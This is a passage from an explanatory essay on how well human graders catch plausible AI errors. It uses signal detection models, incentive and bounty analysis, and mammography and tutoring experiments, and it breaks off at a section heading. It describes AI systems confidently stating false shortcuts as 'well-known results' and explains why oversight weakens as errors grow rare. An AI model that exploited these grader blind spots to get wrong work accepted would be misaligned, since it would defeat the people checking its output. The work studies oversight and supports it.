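# Whether expertise, review time and incentives protect graders from plausible AI errors

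## What graders of AI work do and how their misses are counted

A grader of AI work is a person who judges whether an AI system's output, such as a mathematical proof, a diagnosis, a research summary or a computer program, is correct. Developers use these judgments to compare systems and train new ones, and clinics, journals and software firms need them before they act on the output. People who rely on graders tend to trust them because the graders know the field, have time to read closely or stand to gain from being careful. Whether graders deserve that trust depends on how often they read a wrong answer, find nothing wrong with it and pass it.

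### Why people still do the checking

A program can mark an answer by comparing it with a key, but long pieces of reasoning often have no key, and the last line can be correct even when earlier steps are wrong. *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) contains 77 research-level mathematics problems that ask for a full proof. The mathematician who wrote each problem graded the AI systems' proofs from zero to three. Many of the problems also have follow-up questions with a single final answer, which a program marks. On the 45 problems with both kinds of mark, the correlation between the two was 0.51, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation, so correct final answers are only a rough guide to which proofs are sound.

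Two mechanical methods can substitute for a human reader, but neither can yet do all of the checking. One is formal proof, in which someone rewrites the argument in a language such as Lean and a computer checks every step. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version in late November. The rest need human readers. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* pointed out that even when a result has a Lean proof, mathematicians still have to assess its assumptions and significance.

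The other substitute is an AI grader. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) introduces *ProofAutoGrader*, whose scores correlated at 0.87 with those of human experts across 170 internal models. The paper recommends using it in addition to human verification, because a good average can hide wrong verdicts on individual proofs. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes a different automatic grader that gave credit for polished frameworks and technical vocabulary without checking the conditions the argument needed. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on unpublished research problems, still used two or three referees per submission for the batch it completed in October 2026.

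### An error that looks like good work

Suppose someone asks an AI system for the smallest value of (x + 1/y)(y + 4/x) when x and y are positive. The system answers 8. Its explanation is that the sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the square root of their product, so x + 1/y is at least 2√(x/y) and y + 4/x is at least 4√(y/x). The square roots cancel when these bounds are multiplied, so the expression is at least 8, and its smallest value is 8.

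The rule is valid, both bounds are correct, and the expression never falls below 8. Only the last step, which takes 8 as the minimum, is false. The expression x + 1/y reaches its bound only when xy = 1, and y + 4/x reaches its bound only when xy = 4, so they can't both reach their bounds at once and the product never equals 8. Multiplying out the brackets gives 5 + xy + 4/(xy), which is smallest when xy = 2, so the true minimum is 9. A grader who checks the algebra line by line will find nothing to correct, because the mistake is an unstated assumption that both bounds can be reached together.

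This is a plausible error, a mistake that has no surface signs because the rest of the work reads as fluent and competent. Schmitt and colleagues found the same pattern at research level. The AI systems they tested typically made the problem much easier with a single simplifying assumption or false claim, which they stated confidently, sometimes as a "well-known result". Different systems occasionally took the same false shortcut, and in those cases their agreement would have given a grader no evidence that the answer was correct.

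A single error can also affect several papers. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day because a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and affected two related papers.

Plausible errors in other fields can be harder to locate in a single line. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, asked ten scientists to check a small open-source model's answers to questions about their own papers. Asked what a diffractive optic is, the model replied that it modifies light through "reflection, refraction, absorption, and diffusion". This sounds plausible to an outsider, but the scientist who had asked the question objected that such a device works by diffraction, as its name indicates, which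 is a different process from the ones the model listed.

### Counting catches and misses

A grader might read 100 AI answers, 20 of which are wrong, and flag 15 as wrong. Of those 15, ten are actually wrong and five are correct.

| | Really wrong | Really correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Accepted | 10 | 75 | 85 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The prevalence of errors is the share of the batch that is wrong, here 20%. The catch rate is the share of wrong answers that the grader flags, here 10 of 20, or 50%. The other ten are misses. The false alarm rate is the share of correct answers that the grader flags, here 5 of 80, or about 6%. Ten of the 85 answers the grader accepts are wrong, so grading has lowered the share of errors from 20% to about 12%.

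Reports of grading often omit all of these figures and instead give overall agreement, the share of all verdicts that were right. Here it is 85%, since the grader was right about ten wrong answers and 75 correct ones. That is only five points higher than the 80% a grader would score by accepting every answer unread. The comparison is worse when errors are rarer. If only 5% of answers were wrong and the grader kept the same catch rate and false alarm rate, agreement would rise to about 92% without any improvement in the grading, while accepting every answer unread would score 95%.

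Schmitt and colleagues had several judges grade a small subset of answers, and the judges agreed on the overall score about 90% of the time. This suggests that the scale is workable, but it doesn't show what share of errors the judges caught, because two judges who overlook the same false step also agree.

The false alarm rate is easy to confuse with the share of flags that are mistaken. In the batch above, a third of the flags (5 of 15) are mistaken, but the false alarm rate is 6%. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), an AI judge did the grading. Two experts reviewed all 29 flags it had raised against AI-written proofs. They confirmed 26 and rejected three, so about 10% of the flags were mistaken. In those three, the judge had flagged the proof for omitting a case that the statement to be proved did not require. Calculating the false alarm rate would require the number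 of correct proofs the judge examined, and calculating the catch rate would require a search for errors in the proofs it let through. Papers also use different names for these errors. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), a "false positive" is a wrong proof that the evaluator accepts, which this section calls a miss.

Counting a grader's misses requires knowing which answers are wrong. Experimenters can ensure this by planting errors. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) did so for a set of hard science questions in *FindTheFlaws*. A language model drafted flawed solutions, and specialists then reworked most of them to make the errors subtle enough to deceive a non-expert, even one with time to search the internet. The drawback of planting errors is that the experimenter also chooses how common and how subtle they are. Half of the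 proofs in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* are wrong, for instance, and a grader who encounters errors that often may read more warily than one who rarely encounters them.

Studies also have to set a threshold for what counts as an error. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) sorted AI-written proofs into four grades, from essentially flawless to rejected, and passed those that needed at most minor revisions. A stricter threshold would have turned some passes into errors. A grader can also reject a wrong answer for the wrong reason, by objecting to a step that was sound. That rejection counts as a success in a plain catch rate, which is why Recchia and colleagues recorded the location or nature of each error as well as its presence.

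A catch rate alone does not show how skilled a grader is, because anyone can raise it by objecting to more answers. Signal detection theory therefore uses two separate measures. Discrimination (d′) is how well a grader tells wrong answers from correct ones, and the criterion is how much suspicion the grader needs before objecting.

### Four things that people call expertise

"Expert" can refer to knowledge of the exact subfield, years of experience, a credential, or familiarity with AI tools. One person may have all four, but people often have only some of them, so a finding about one provides little evidence about the others.

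A grader's expertise is narrower than the name of their discipline suggests. First Proof recruited 30 mathematicians to referee ten problems, three for each, from names the problems' authors had proposed. When OpenAI released its manuscripts, the number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked through thirty related to his specialty, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Those were about 4% of the release, and he would read most of the others as a very able mathematician from outside the subfield.

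A credential certifies broad training, which may not cover the topic being graded. Of the 20 specialists who checked the science questions for *FindTheFlaws*, 17 had a doctorate in a relevant field, yet some questions had to be reassigned because the first specialist reported too little expertise in the topic. In the medical part of the project, nine clinicians shared a set of difficult exam questions, and each matched the official key on between 51% and 59% of the questions they answered. A doctor who had not yet completed registration and a surgical resident tied for second place, ahead of most of the fully licensed doctors. Each clinician answered only 34 to 70 questions, so the gaps are too small to rank anyone, and the results concern answering rather than grading, but a full licence did not distinguish the clinicians who agreed most with the key.

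Long experience does not guarantee attention to every kind of error. The ten scientists whom Martin-Boyle and colleagues observed had between 10 and 45 years of research experience and were reading about their own work. All ten noticed places where the model had misinterpreted a paper, but their knowledge of the subject did not lead most of them to check the references. By the study's tally, one scientist noticed fabricated citation details unprompted and eight noticed them with a checklist of error types, though the accompanying text names only five of the eight. The checklist always came second, so some of the gain may be due to a second look.

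Familiarity with AI tools helps graders spot other faults. When Martin-Boyle and colleagues developed the checklist, scientists and a language-model developer separately labelled the faults in the same kind of answers. Of the 49 distinct labels, 20 were common to both sides, 15 came only from the scientists and 14 only from the developer. The developer concentrated on how well the model extracted information and handled different formats. In one answer about tests of a microphone array, the developer noted missing detail, while the scientist saw that the model had confused the order of the tests. Knowing how language models fail therefore does not by itself equip a grader to judge aeroacoustics.

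### Grading, taking advice and answering

Studies that seem to measure grading often measure how people take advice. A grader receives a finished answer and judges whether it is right. A person taking advice is trying to solve a problem and sees the AI's suggestion before settling on an answer. Experimenters can count how often people give the wrong answer the AI suggested, but this is not a miss rate, because those people were not asked to judge the suggestion and might have given the same answer without it. Someone who rejects the wrong suggestion may also give a different wrong answer.

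Answering a question without help is a third task, and skill at it only partly transfers to grading. A person who can solve the problem can compare the AI's answer with their own. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) argues that an AI grader that cannot solve a problem cannot tell how serious a gap in a proof is or whether anyone could repair it, even though checking a proof seems easier than finding one. This plausibly holds for people too, although the paper does not test them. But comparing final answers does not catch errors that leave the final answer intact. When Recchia and colleagues had a model corrupt 95 worked solutions, four still reached the right result despite significant calculation errors.

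The clinicians in Recchia and colleagues' study did two of these jobs at once. Each saw an exam question with GPT-4's long answer, chose an answer and evaluated GPT-4's. They reported spending a median of 29 minutes per question and could look things up. The questions had been selected so that GPT-4 was right on only a fifth of them, yet the nine clinicians together agreed with its answer on about 54%, and a tenth clinician, who answered the whole set, agreed even more often.

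The design does not establish whether this was automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output against other available evidence. Every clinician answered with GPT-4's text in view, so the study cannot show how often they would have made the same choice unaided. The answer key is also open to doubt. On 97 of the 319 questions, neither of the two clinicians who answered chose the official answer, and Recchia and colleagues set those questions aside as unreliable.

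Evidence on what protects graders includes a formal model of detection, experiments with wrong advice or planted errors, and close studies of mathematicians and referees reading proofs. Records from journals, screening programmes and workplaces show what checkers miss and how time and fatigue affect them. Pay experiments, bounty schemes and studies of confidence help show whether incentives work and whether graders know how well they check.

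## A signal detection model of expertise, time and pay

Expertise, time and pay could each raise a grader's catch rate, either by improving discrimination or by lowering the criterion. Signal detection theory separates these two effects. Radar researchers developed it in the mid-twentieth century to describe how operators distinguish real signals from noise, and psychologists then applied it to perception and memory. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI systems and have to detect inaccurate or unfair outputs.

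### Two bell curves and a cutoff

The model treats a grader's suspicion of an item as a single number. An odd step or a missing justification raises it, and a familiar argument lowers it. Some sound proofs look strange, so the scores for correct items spread out in a bell curve. In the simplest version of the model, the scores for wrong items form a second bell curve with the same width but a higher average. The two curves overlap because a plausible error can look cleaner than an awkward but correct proof.

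Discrimination, d′, is the distance between the two peaks, measured in standard deviations of the curves. At d′ = 0 the curves coincide and the grader can't tell wrong items from correct ones. A grader shown one wrong and one correct item side by side would find the wrong one more suspicious about 86% of the time at d′ = 1.5 and about 92% of the time at d′ = 2.

The criterion, c, is a cutoff on the same scale. The grader flags every item whose suspicion lies above the cutoff and accepts the rest. If zero is the midpoint between the two peaks, a positive c means that the grader needs a lot of suspicion before objecting, and a negative c means that a little is enough. The catch rate is then the area under the wrong-item curve to the right of the cutoff, and the false alarm rate is the area under the correct-item curve to the right of the same cutoff:

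catch rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

false alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Researchers can also calculate d′ from the two observed rates. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* gives the usual formula, d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate), where the function z is the inverse of Φ. The grader in the earlier batch of 100 answers caught 50% of the errors and wrongly flagged about 6% of the correct answers, which gives a d′ of about 1.5. A grader who caught 77% and wrongly flagged 23% would have about the same d′. The second grader catches many more errors but is no better at telling wrong answers from correct ones. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015) state in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* that, for a given overlap between the curves, misses can fall only if false alarms rise.

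### The cutoff that pays best

Where a grader should put the cutoff depends on how common errors are and on what each verdict is worth. If an item is wrong, flagging it earns the value of a catch and avoids the cost of a miss. If the item is correct, flagging it gives up the value of a correct acceptance and incurs the cost of a false alarm. The grader should flag when the first sum, weighted by the chance that the item is wrong, exceeds the second, weighted by the chance that it is correct. For prevalence p, this gives

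β = ((1 − p)/p) × (value of a correct acceptance + cost of a false alarm) / (value of a catch + cost of a miss)

c = ln β / d′

β is a ratio. It is how many times more common a given level of suspicion must be among wrong items than among correct ones before flagging pays. Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024), in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, derive the same cutoff in more general notation.

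Suppose a grader with a d′ of 1.5 reads 1,000 AI answers, of which 100 are wrong, and earns $1 for every right verdict and nothing for a wrong one. The payoffs are equal, so β is 900/100 = 9 and c is ln 9 / 1.5, or about 1.46. The grader catches about 24 of the 100 errors and raises about 12 false alarms.

That grader misses three-quarters of the errors even when following the policy that earns the most. An answer at the midpoint between the curves is equally typical of wrong and correct work, but it is 90% likely to be correct because 90% of all the answers are, so the grader earns more by accepting it. This policy earns only about $912, compared with $900 for accepting every answer unread.

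Now the employer adds a bounty, so that a catch earns $9 and a correct acceptance still earns $1. β falls to 1 and the cutoff moves to the midpoint. The same grader now catches about 77 errors and raises about 204 false alarms. The grader's ability to read the answers has not changed. Leaving the cutoff where it was would have earned about $1,102, and moving it earns about $1,392. (The formula depends on the value of a catch and the cost of a miss added together. If each miss already cost the grader $1, a catch would have to earn only $8 to move the cutoff to the midpoint.)

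If discrimination improves instead, with d′ rising to 2.0 at the original payoffs, the grader catches about 46 errors and raises about 16 false alarms. False alarms rise slightly because stronger evidence justifies more flags, but a smaller share of those flags are mistaken.

| Case | d′ | c | Catches (of 100) | False alarms (of 900) | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 for each right verdict | 1.5 | 1.46 | 24 | 12 | 91% |
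| $9 for a catch | 1.5 | 0 | 77 | 204 | 77% |
| Better discrimination, original pay | 2.0 | 1.10 | 46 | 16 | 93% |

A bounty can therefore triple the catch rate without improving the grader's ability to tell errors from correct answers. To catch as many errors at the original pay, the grader would need a d′ of about 3, twice the starting value, and would then raise about 12 false alarms instead of the 204 raised under the bounty. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) likewise argues that a single accuracy score for AI overseers cannot show whether discrimination or the criterion has changed.

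The additional suspicion may still be worthwhile. In the example, the bounty yields about 54 more catches and 192 more false alarms, or between three and four false alarms for each additional catch. If a second reader can dismiss a false alarm in ten minutes, each additional catch takes a little over half an hour of that reader's time. That is little time to spend catching an error in a drug dose, but a lot for a typing error.

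Real graders may move the cutoff less than the formula implies they should. Lynn and colleagues cite several experiments in which people did not easily adapt their cutoff to the payoffs. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that an AI's recommendation also affects how much evidence an analyst considers sufficient, so a grader who sees the AI's verdict first may apply a different cutoff from one who does not.

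### Rare errors, false reports and errors the grader cannot see

The formula also explains why a good AI system is hard to grade. If only 1% of the answers are wrong, β rises to 99 at equal payoffs, and the grader with a d′ of 1.5 catches about one error in a hundred. In a batch of 1,000 answers with ten errors, that grader will probably flag nothing. The $9 bounty raises the expected number of errors caught to two, with about nine false alarms. These results don't depend on the grader being tired or careless. A grader who wants to be right as often as possible should lean towards accepting answers from a source that is nearly always right. Experiments on long sessions and rare errors test how far people behave that way. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) similarly concludes that when an AI is more accurate than the person it advises, a lean towards acceptance improves the person's accuracy.

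Bounty schemes often pay for genuine errors but not for correct acceptances. If false reports also carry no penalty, the numerator of the payoff fraction is zero. Maniscalco and colleagues note that the best cutoff is then undefined, and in practice the grader earns most by flagging every item. A small penalty for false reports prevents this. At 10% prevalence, a random flag earns an average of 90 cents from a $9 bounty and loses the same amount to a $1 penalty, so blind flagging loses money if the penalty is above $1. The time it takes to write up a report also acts as a penalty.

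Larger penalties for false alarms reduce real catches as well as false alarms. If the grader in the main example earns the $9 bounty but loses $2 for each false alarm, the best cutoff yields about 51 catches and 62 false alarms. At a penalty of $8, the bounty and the penalty cancel out, and the grader is back to 24 catches and 12 false alarms. Lynn and colleagues propose adding loss aversion to the model, the finding that people weigh losses more heavily than gains. If a grader treated the $2 penalty as if it were $4, catches would drop from 51 to about 37.

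No combination of bounty and penalty helps a grader recognize an error they lack the knowledge to see. Such an error looks no more suspicious to the grader than a correct answer, so they flag it only at the false alarm rate, which is about 1% at the original pay and 23% under the $9 bounty. The extra catches are luck, because the grader is simply flagging more answers. In the extreme case, a grader with a d′ of 0 for the whole batch should accept everything if a catch pays less than $9 and flag everything if it pays more. At $10, this grader catches every error but also raises 900 false alarms. A scheme that required graders to explain what is wrong, and checked their explanations, would pay nothing for most of those catches.

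### When a paid grader stops checking

These examples all hold d′ fixed. A grader can usually raise it by spending longer on an item, but each extra minute tends to add less than the one before, and the grader's knowledge limits how high it can go. Suppose a grader's d′ rises from 0 towards a limit of 2.5, closing half of the remaining gap every ten minutes. At 10% prevalence and equal payoffs, the catch rate would be about 13% after ten minutes, 41% after 20, 54% after 30 and 59% after 40. The first ten minutes add little because the evidence is still too weak to outweigh the expectation that the answer is correct.

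A grader who works for a per-error bounty has a reason to stop when the expected bounty from another minute equals the cost of that minute. The condition is easiest to calculate if the grader reports an error only after locating it, so that false alarms drop out. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, borrows a rule from search theory for this case. The chance of finding an error within t minutes, if there is one, is 1 − e^(−t/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find it. The grader then stops when

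prevalence × bounty × (1/κ) × e^(−t/κ) = cost of a minute

Suppose a grader needs five minutes on average to find an error, values a minute at $1 and can earn a $200 bounty for finding one. If 10% of items contain errors, the grader checks each item for about seven minutes and catches 75% of the errors. At 5%, the grader checks for three and a half minutes and catches half. At 2.5%, the expected bounty from even the first minute is no more than the $1 that minute is worth, so the grader doesn't check. In all three cases, 2.5% of the items have errors that the grader misses. Lijo proves the general result for a worker who knows the true error rate. As the AI improves, the worker spends less time checking and the rate of missed errors stays the same, until the AI is good enough that checking is no longer worthwhile.

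Graders who underestimate how often errors occur will stop checking too early. In Lijo's model, a worker who underestimates the error rate tenfold, and needs five minutes on average to find an error, saves about 12 minutes per task but loses about 33 once the harm from missed errors is counted. Overestimating the rate tenfold loses only about seven minutes. Lijo tested part of this on an AI reviewer of business briefs, each with nine figures to check. When given an error rate ten times too low, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief than when given the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs rather than none. The experiment supports the model's logic, but an AI following explicit costs in a prompt is weak evidence about people.

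An employer must also offer more when errors are rarer. To keep the catch rate at 75% when prevalence falls from 10% to 1%, the bounty in the example has to rise from $200 to $2,000. The expected payout stays at $15 per item, because there are a tenth as many errors to pay for. Paying for accuracy costs far more, because someone who checks and corrects AI answers for a fixed sum per correct final answer also collects that sum whenever the AI was already right. To get the same seven minutes of checking, the employer would have to offer $200 per correct answer at 10% prevalence and $2,000 at 1%, and pay it on nearly every item.

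*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a general version of this. If pay can't be negative, depends only on whether final answers are correct and rises linearly with accuracy, the expected pay needed to sustain a given effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p. More elaborate schemes, including random spot checks and pay for agreement with other workers, can slow this growth but can't stop it. The result extends work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who call the problem the human-AI contracting paradox. Bastani and Cachon conclude that an employer may rationally prefer a less reliable AI system because it keeps people engaged, according to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*.

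Yin and colleagues propose that the employer plant errors in a small random share of the AI's outputs and pay a bonus for each one the worker corrects. The worker's reward for effort then depends on how many errors the employer plants rather than how many the AI makes. In the running example, a $400 bonus with errors planted in 5% of the items would keep the catch rate at 75% however good the AI became. This works only if workers can't tell planted errors from natural ones, and Yin and colleagues acknowledge that the planted errors need to resemble the AI's own. Plausible errors are the hardest kind to imitate, so a grader might learn to catch the planted errors and still miss the AI's plausible ones.

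### Predictions for experts, slow readers and well-paid graders

Domain expertise should raise the ceiling on d′ and shorten the time it takes to find an error, but it need not lead to longer reading. With the $200 bounty and 10% prevalence, a grader who takes five minutes on average to find an error and one who takes ten will both choose to check for about seven minutes, but the first will catch 75% of the errors and the second 50%. A grader who takes 20 minutes will not check at all. So the time graders spend on an item is a poor guide to how many errors they catch, unless their knowledge is similar.

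*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) shows that differences like these can produce sudden changes in behaviour. In its model, a worker decides whether to do a task by hand or give it to an AI, and how hard to check the result. The worker does best to choose one or the other outright, so a tiny difference in checking ability can separate someone who does the work by hand from someone who gives it to the AI and barely checks the result. Neither worker is lazy or biased, since each weighs the consequences for themselves, which may be very different from the harm a missed error does to the institution.

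Expertise can also shift the criterion. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists prior beliefs, experience and the perceived consequences of errors among the influences on how overseers interpret what they notice. An expert who has seen an AI system do well for months may expect few errors and object less often, which could offset part of the gain in discrimination. An expert who dislikes the system could have a high catch rate because they object more often.

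More time should help only while d′ is below its ceiling, and only if the grader uses it. Even if an employer allows an hour per proof, close attention is tiring and the grader could be doing something else. Without a reason to keep looking, the grader may finish early or spend the hour reading without much effort.

Higher pay can shift the criterion immediately, and it can also get graders to check more, which raises d′. The second effect should help most where graders can find the errors but have not thought it worth the effort. Doubling the $200 bounty raises the catch rate from 75% to about 88% for the grader who needs five minutes, from 50% to 75% for the one who needs ten, and from zero to 50% for the one who needs 20. It does not change the catch rate for a grader who needs 40 minutes or more. A pay experiment with only novices or only fast experts could therefore correctly find that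 pay has almost no effect on its participants.

### Where the model fits badly

The model assumes that the grader gives one verdict on each item, but a referee searches a long paper for an unknown number of mistakes. If a paper contains three errors and the referee has a 50% chance of catching each one independently, the chance of finding at least one is about 88%, but the chance of finding all three is only about 13%. Judged by the number of flawed papers correctly rejected, this referee would look excellent despite missing half the errors on average. The false alarm rate also has no clear meaning in such a search, because nobody can count the sound passages that the referee might have wrongly challenged. Lijo's rule for checking time also assumes at most one important error per draft and a steady chance of finding it. Under other detection curves, the exact relationship between error rate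 and checking time no longer holds, although too much trust still never makes the work slower or better.

Disputed ground truth is a separate problem, because the model requires every item to be either correct or wrong. Mathematicians can disagree about whether a gap in a proof is serious, and clinicians disputed many of the official answers in the study by Recchia and colleagues. Even a few mistakes in the answer key can distort the results. Suppose the key for the 1,000 answers wrongly marks 5% of the 900 correct ones as errors. A perfect grader would flag the 100 real errors and none of the other 45, and so would appear to catch only 69% of errors. Under a bounty, the same problem also affects how graders behave, because they earn money for what the adjudicator accepts as an error and have less reason to report one that the adjudicator is likely to miss.

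The assumption that the two curves are equally wide is also doubtful for AI work. Errors range from glaring to nearly invisible, so suspicion probably varies more among wrong items than among correct ones. Suppose the wrong-item curve is twice as wide as the correct-item curve and peaks 1.5 of the correct-item curve's standard deviations to its right. A strict grader might then catch 36% of errors with a false alarm rate of 1.4%, which gives a d′ of about 1.9 by the usual formula. If a bounty led the same grader to relax the cutoff, the rates might become 65% and 23%, and d′ would fall to about 1.1. The bounty would seem to have damaged the grader's judgment when it had only changed the cutoff. Researchers can guard against this mistake by asking graders to rate their suspicion of each item on a scale, which shows how catches and false alarms trade off across several cutoffs.

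## Experiments comparing experts and novices on the same wrong AI advice

Experiments that give people with different levels of expertise the same machine output, some of it wrong, can show whether expertise improves discrimination or only shifts the criterion. Many of these experiments come from mammography, where readers range from trainees to specialists and researchers can often confirm from a biopsy or a later screening which images contained cancer. Most of the experiments test how people take advice, so they are only indirect evidence about grading.

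### Radiologists and a simulated AI

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard set of categories that helps doctors decide what to do next. A simulated AI system suggested a category for each image. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

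| Experience | Readers | Correct ratings when the AI was right | Correct ratings when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups had nearly the same accuracy when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced group chose the correct category more than twice as often as the inexperienced group, but still got more than half of these cases wrong.

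The advantage of the very experienced readers looks like better discrimination between right and wrong suggestions, because they rejected correct suggestions in about 18% of cases, close to the 20% among the inexperienced. These rates count every wrong answer after a correct suggestion, since giving one means rejecting the suggestion. If every wrong answer after a wrong suggestion came from accepting it, d′, which measures discrimination, would be about 0 for the inexperienced, 0.2 for the moderately experienced and 0.8 for the very experienced. The true values are probably somewhat higher, because a reader can reject a wrong category and then choose another wrong one.

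Dratsch and colleagues also calculated an index of how strongly ratings followed the AI when it suggested too high a category, an error that can lead to unnecessary tests. The index averaged 4.0 for inexperienced readers, 2.4 for moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for very experienced readers. The inexperienced readers' low confidence in their own reading gave them good reason to defer. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*, they gave the AI's accuracy a median rating of nine out of ten and their own skill a median of two.

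The middle group was much closer in experience to the inexperienced group than to the top group. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the inexperienced group had read mammograms for a mean of five months, the middle group for 13 months and the top group for 129.6 months (almost 11 years). RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) instead gives the top group an average of more than 15 years, which may include other kinds of radiology. By either figure, only the five readers in the top group had long experience.

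Nobody read the mammograms without the AI, which is a more serious limit. Suppose that inexperienced readers would have rated half of the 12 images correctly on their own, and very experienced readers three-quarters. The wrong suggestions would then have lowered each group's accuracy by about 30 percentage points. Experience would have given no protection against the advice itself, and the experts would have scored higher only because they were more accurate to begin with. The images that came with wrong suggestions may also have been harder than the others, in which case that difficulty caused part of the drop in every group.

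### Tutors who overruled a mostly correct AI

An experiment outside medicine did include unaided judgments. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, recruited 47 trained tutors and 48 people from Prolific, an online platform for research participants. After a short training module on effective praise, participants judged whether tutors' responses to a student met the standard. Each person judged 20 responses without AI and 20 in each of four AI conditions, which showed GPT-4's verdict alone, with highlighted passages, with written reasons, or with both. The verdicts were right on 16 of the 20 responses in each condition, including the first five.

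Each judgment had only two possible answers, so anyone who answered wrongly when the AI was wrong had agreed with it. The answers therefore give a catch rate for the AI's wrong verdicts and a false alarm rate for its correct ones.

| AI output | Tutors: catch rate | Tutors: false alarm rate | Non-tutors: catch rate | Non-tutors: false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 34.0% | 20.6% | 24.5% | 13.4% |
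| With highlighting | 34.6% | 20.2% | 20.8% | 9.9% |
| With written reasons | 25.0% | 15.6% | 20.3% | 11.5% |
| With both | 28.2% | 16.0% | 16.1% | 8.3% |

The tutors caught more wrong verdicts in every condition, but they also rejected more correct ones. They were more sceptical of the AI but no better at telling when it was wrong. For both groups, d′ works out at about 0.4 with the verdict alone and between 0.3 and 0.5 in the other conditions.

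The unaided judgments support this reading. On responses where the AI would have been wrong, tutors working alone were right about 48% of the time and non-tutors about 46%. Seeing the wrong verdict lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points for the tutors and 22 for the non-tutors. Seeing a correct verdict raised it by between four and five points for the tutors and about nine for the non-tutors, so the tutors gave the AI less weight than the non-tutors did, whether it was right or wrong.

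This scepticism lowered the tutors' overall score. Across all conditions, tutors were right 71.2% of the time and non-tutors 74.7%, while a person who always copied the AI would have scored 80%. At the rates in the verdict-only condition, tutors would outscore non-tutors only if the AI was wrong on more than about 43% of responses, assuming neither group became more or less willing to disagree with it.

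Chen and colleagues call the tutors experienced, but their mean age was 22, and without AI they judged 69.6% of responses correctly, compared with 71.4% for the non-tutors. The training module may have removed any advantage the tutors had. The experiment therefore shows how people with a professional identity behave when they have no measurable advantage at the task, but it can't show what effect deeper knowledge would have had.

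Across the two groups, people who saw written reasons accepted more wrong verdicts and more correct ones, and overall accuracy did not change significantly. A fluent explanation seems to have made both groups more likely to agree, whether or not the verdict was right. Tutors spent about six seconds on a response when they saw only the verdict and about ten when they also had the reasons to read.

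### Skilled readers on difficult cancers

The tutors and the radiologists in the simulated-AI experiment were classed by title or years of experience. Skill can also be measured directly, by how well each person does without the machine. A British trial published in 2004 allowed this because its fifty professionals read 180 mammograms, 60 of which showed cancer, once with computer-aided detection and once without. This older kind of software marks suspicious areas on an image. The trial found that the software had no significant average effect on how many cancers the readers caught, and found no sign that more and less able readers reacted to it differently.

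Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed the data. They scored each reader's unaided skill as the share of cancers the reader recalled for further tests minus the share of healthy cases recalled. They rated each cancer's difficulty by the share of readers who missed it without the software. The software raised the 44 less skilled readers' catch rate on the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points, but lowered the six most skilled readers' rate on the 15 difficult cancers by 14.5 points.

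Those six had caught about 40% of the difficult cancers unaided, compared with 29% for everyone else. A drop of 14.5 points would take them to about 26%, below the unaided rate of the less skilled readers. The software had correctly marked only four of these 15 cancers. Relying on it could therefore hurt only a reader who would have caught the cancer unaided, which the six skilled readers did more often than the others.

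The finding is fragile, though. Povyakalo and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory, and they chose the cut-offs for skill and difficulty after looking at a plot of the results. The 14.5 points amount to about 13 of 90 readings, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 3.4 to 25.7 points. Choosing the six readers with the best unaided scores also selects some who were lucky in that session, and their luck probably would not carry over to the other one. The researchers argue that this was not a large problem, because readers' overall skill scores were not significantly related to how many cancers they caught. The comparison also did not tie the harm to wrong marks in particular. When the researchers split the cancers by whether the software had marked them correctly, the effect on the most skilled readers was not significant in either set.

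The same pattern was weaker in *Who could benefit the most from using a computer-aided detection system*, which compared seven breast radiologists with 13 radiology residents on 70 images that were either normal or contained a mass. With the software, the residents' catch rate rose from 63.1% to 68.2%, while the radiologists' fell from 74.3% to 73.3%. Years of experience did not explain the difference, because the three radiologists with at least ten years improved and the four with less got worse. These groups are too small to support a conclusion about either.

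### When the software leaves a cancer unmarked

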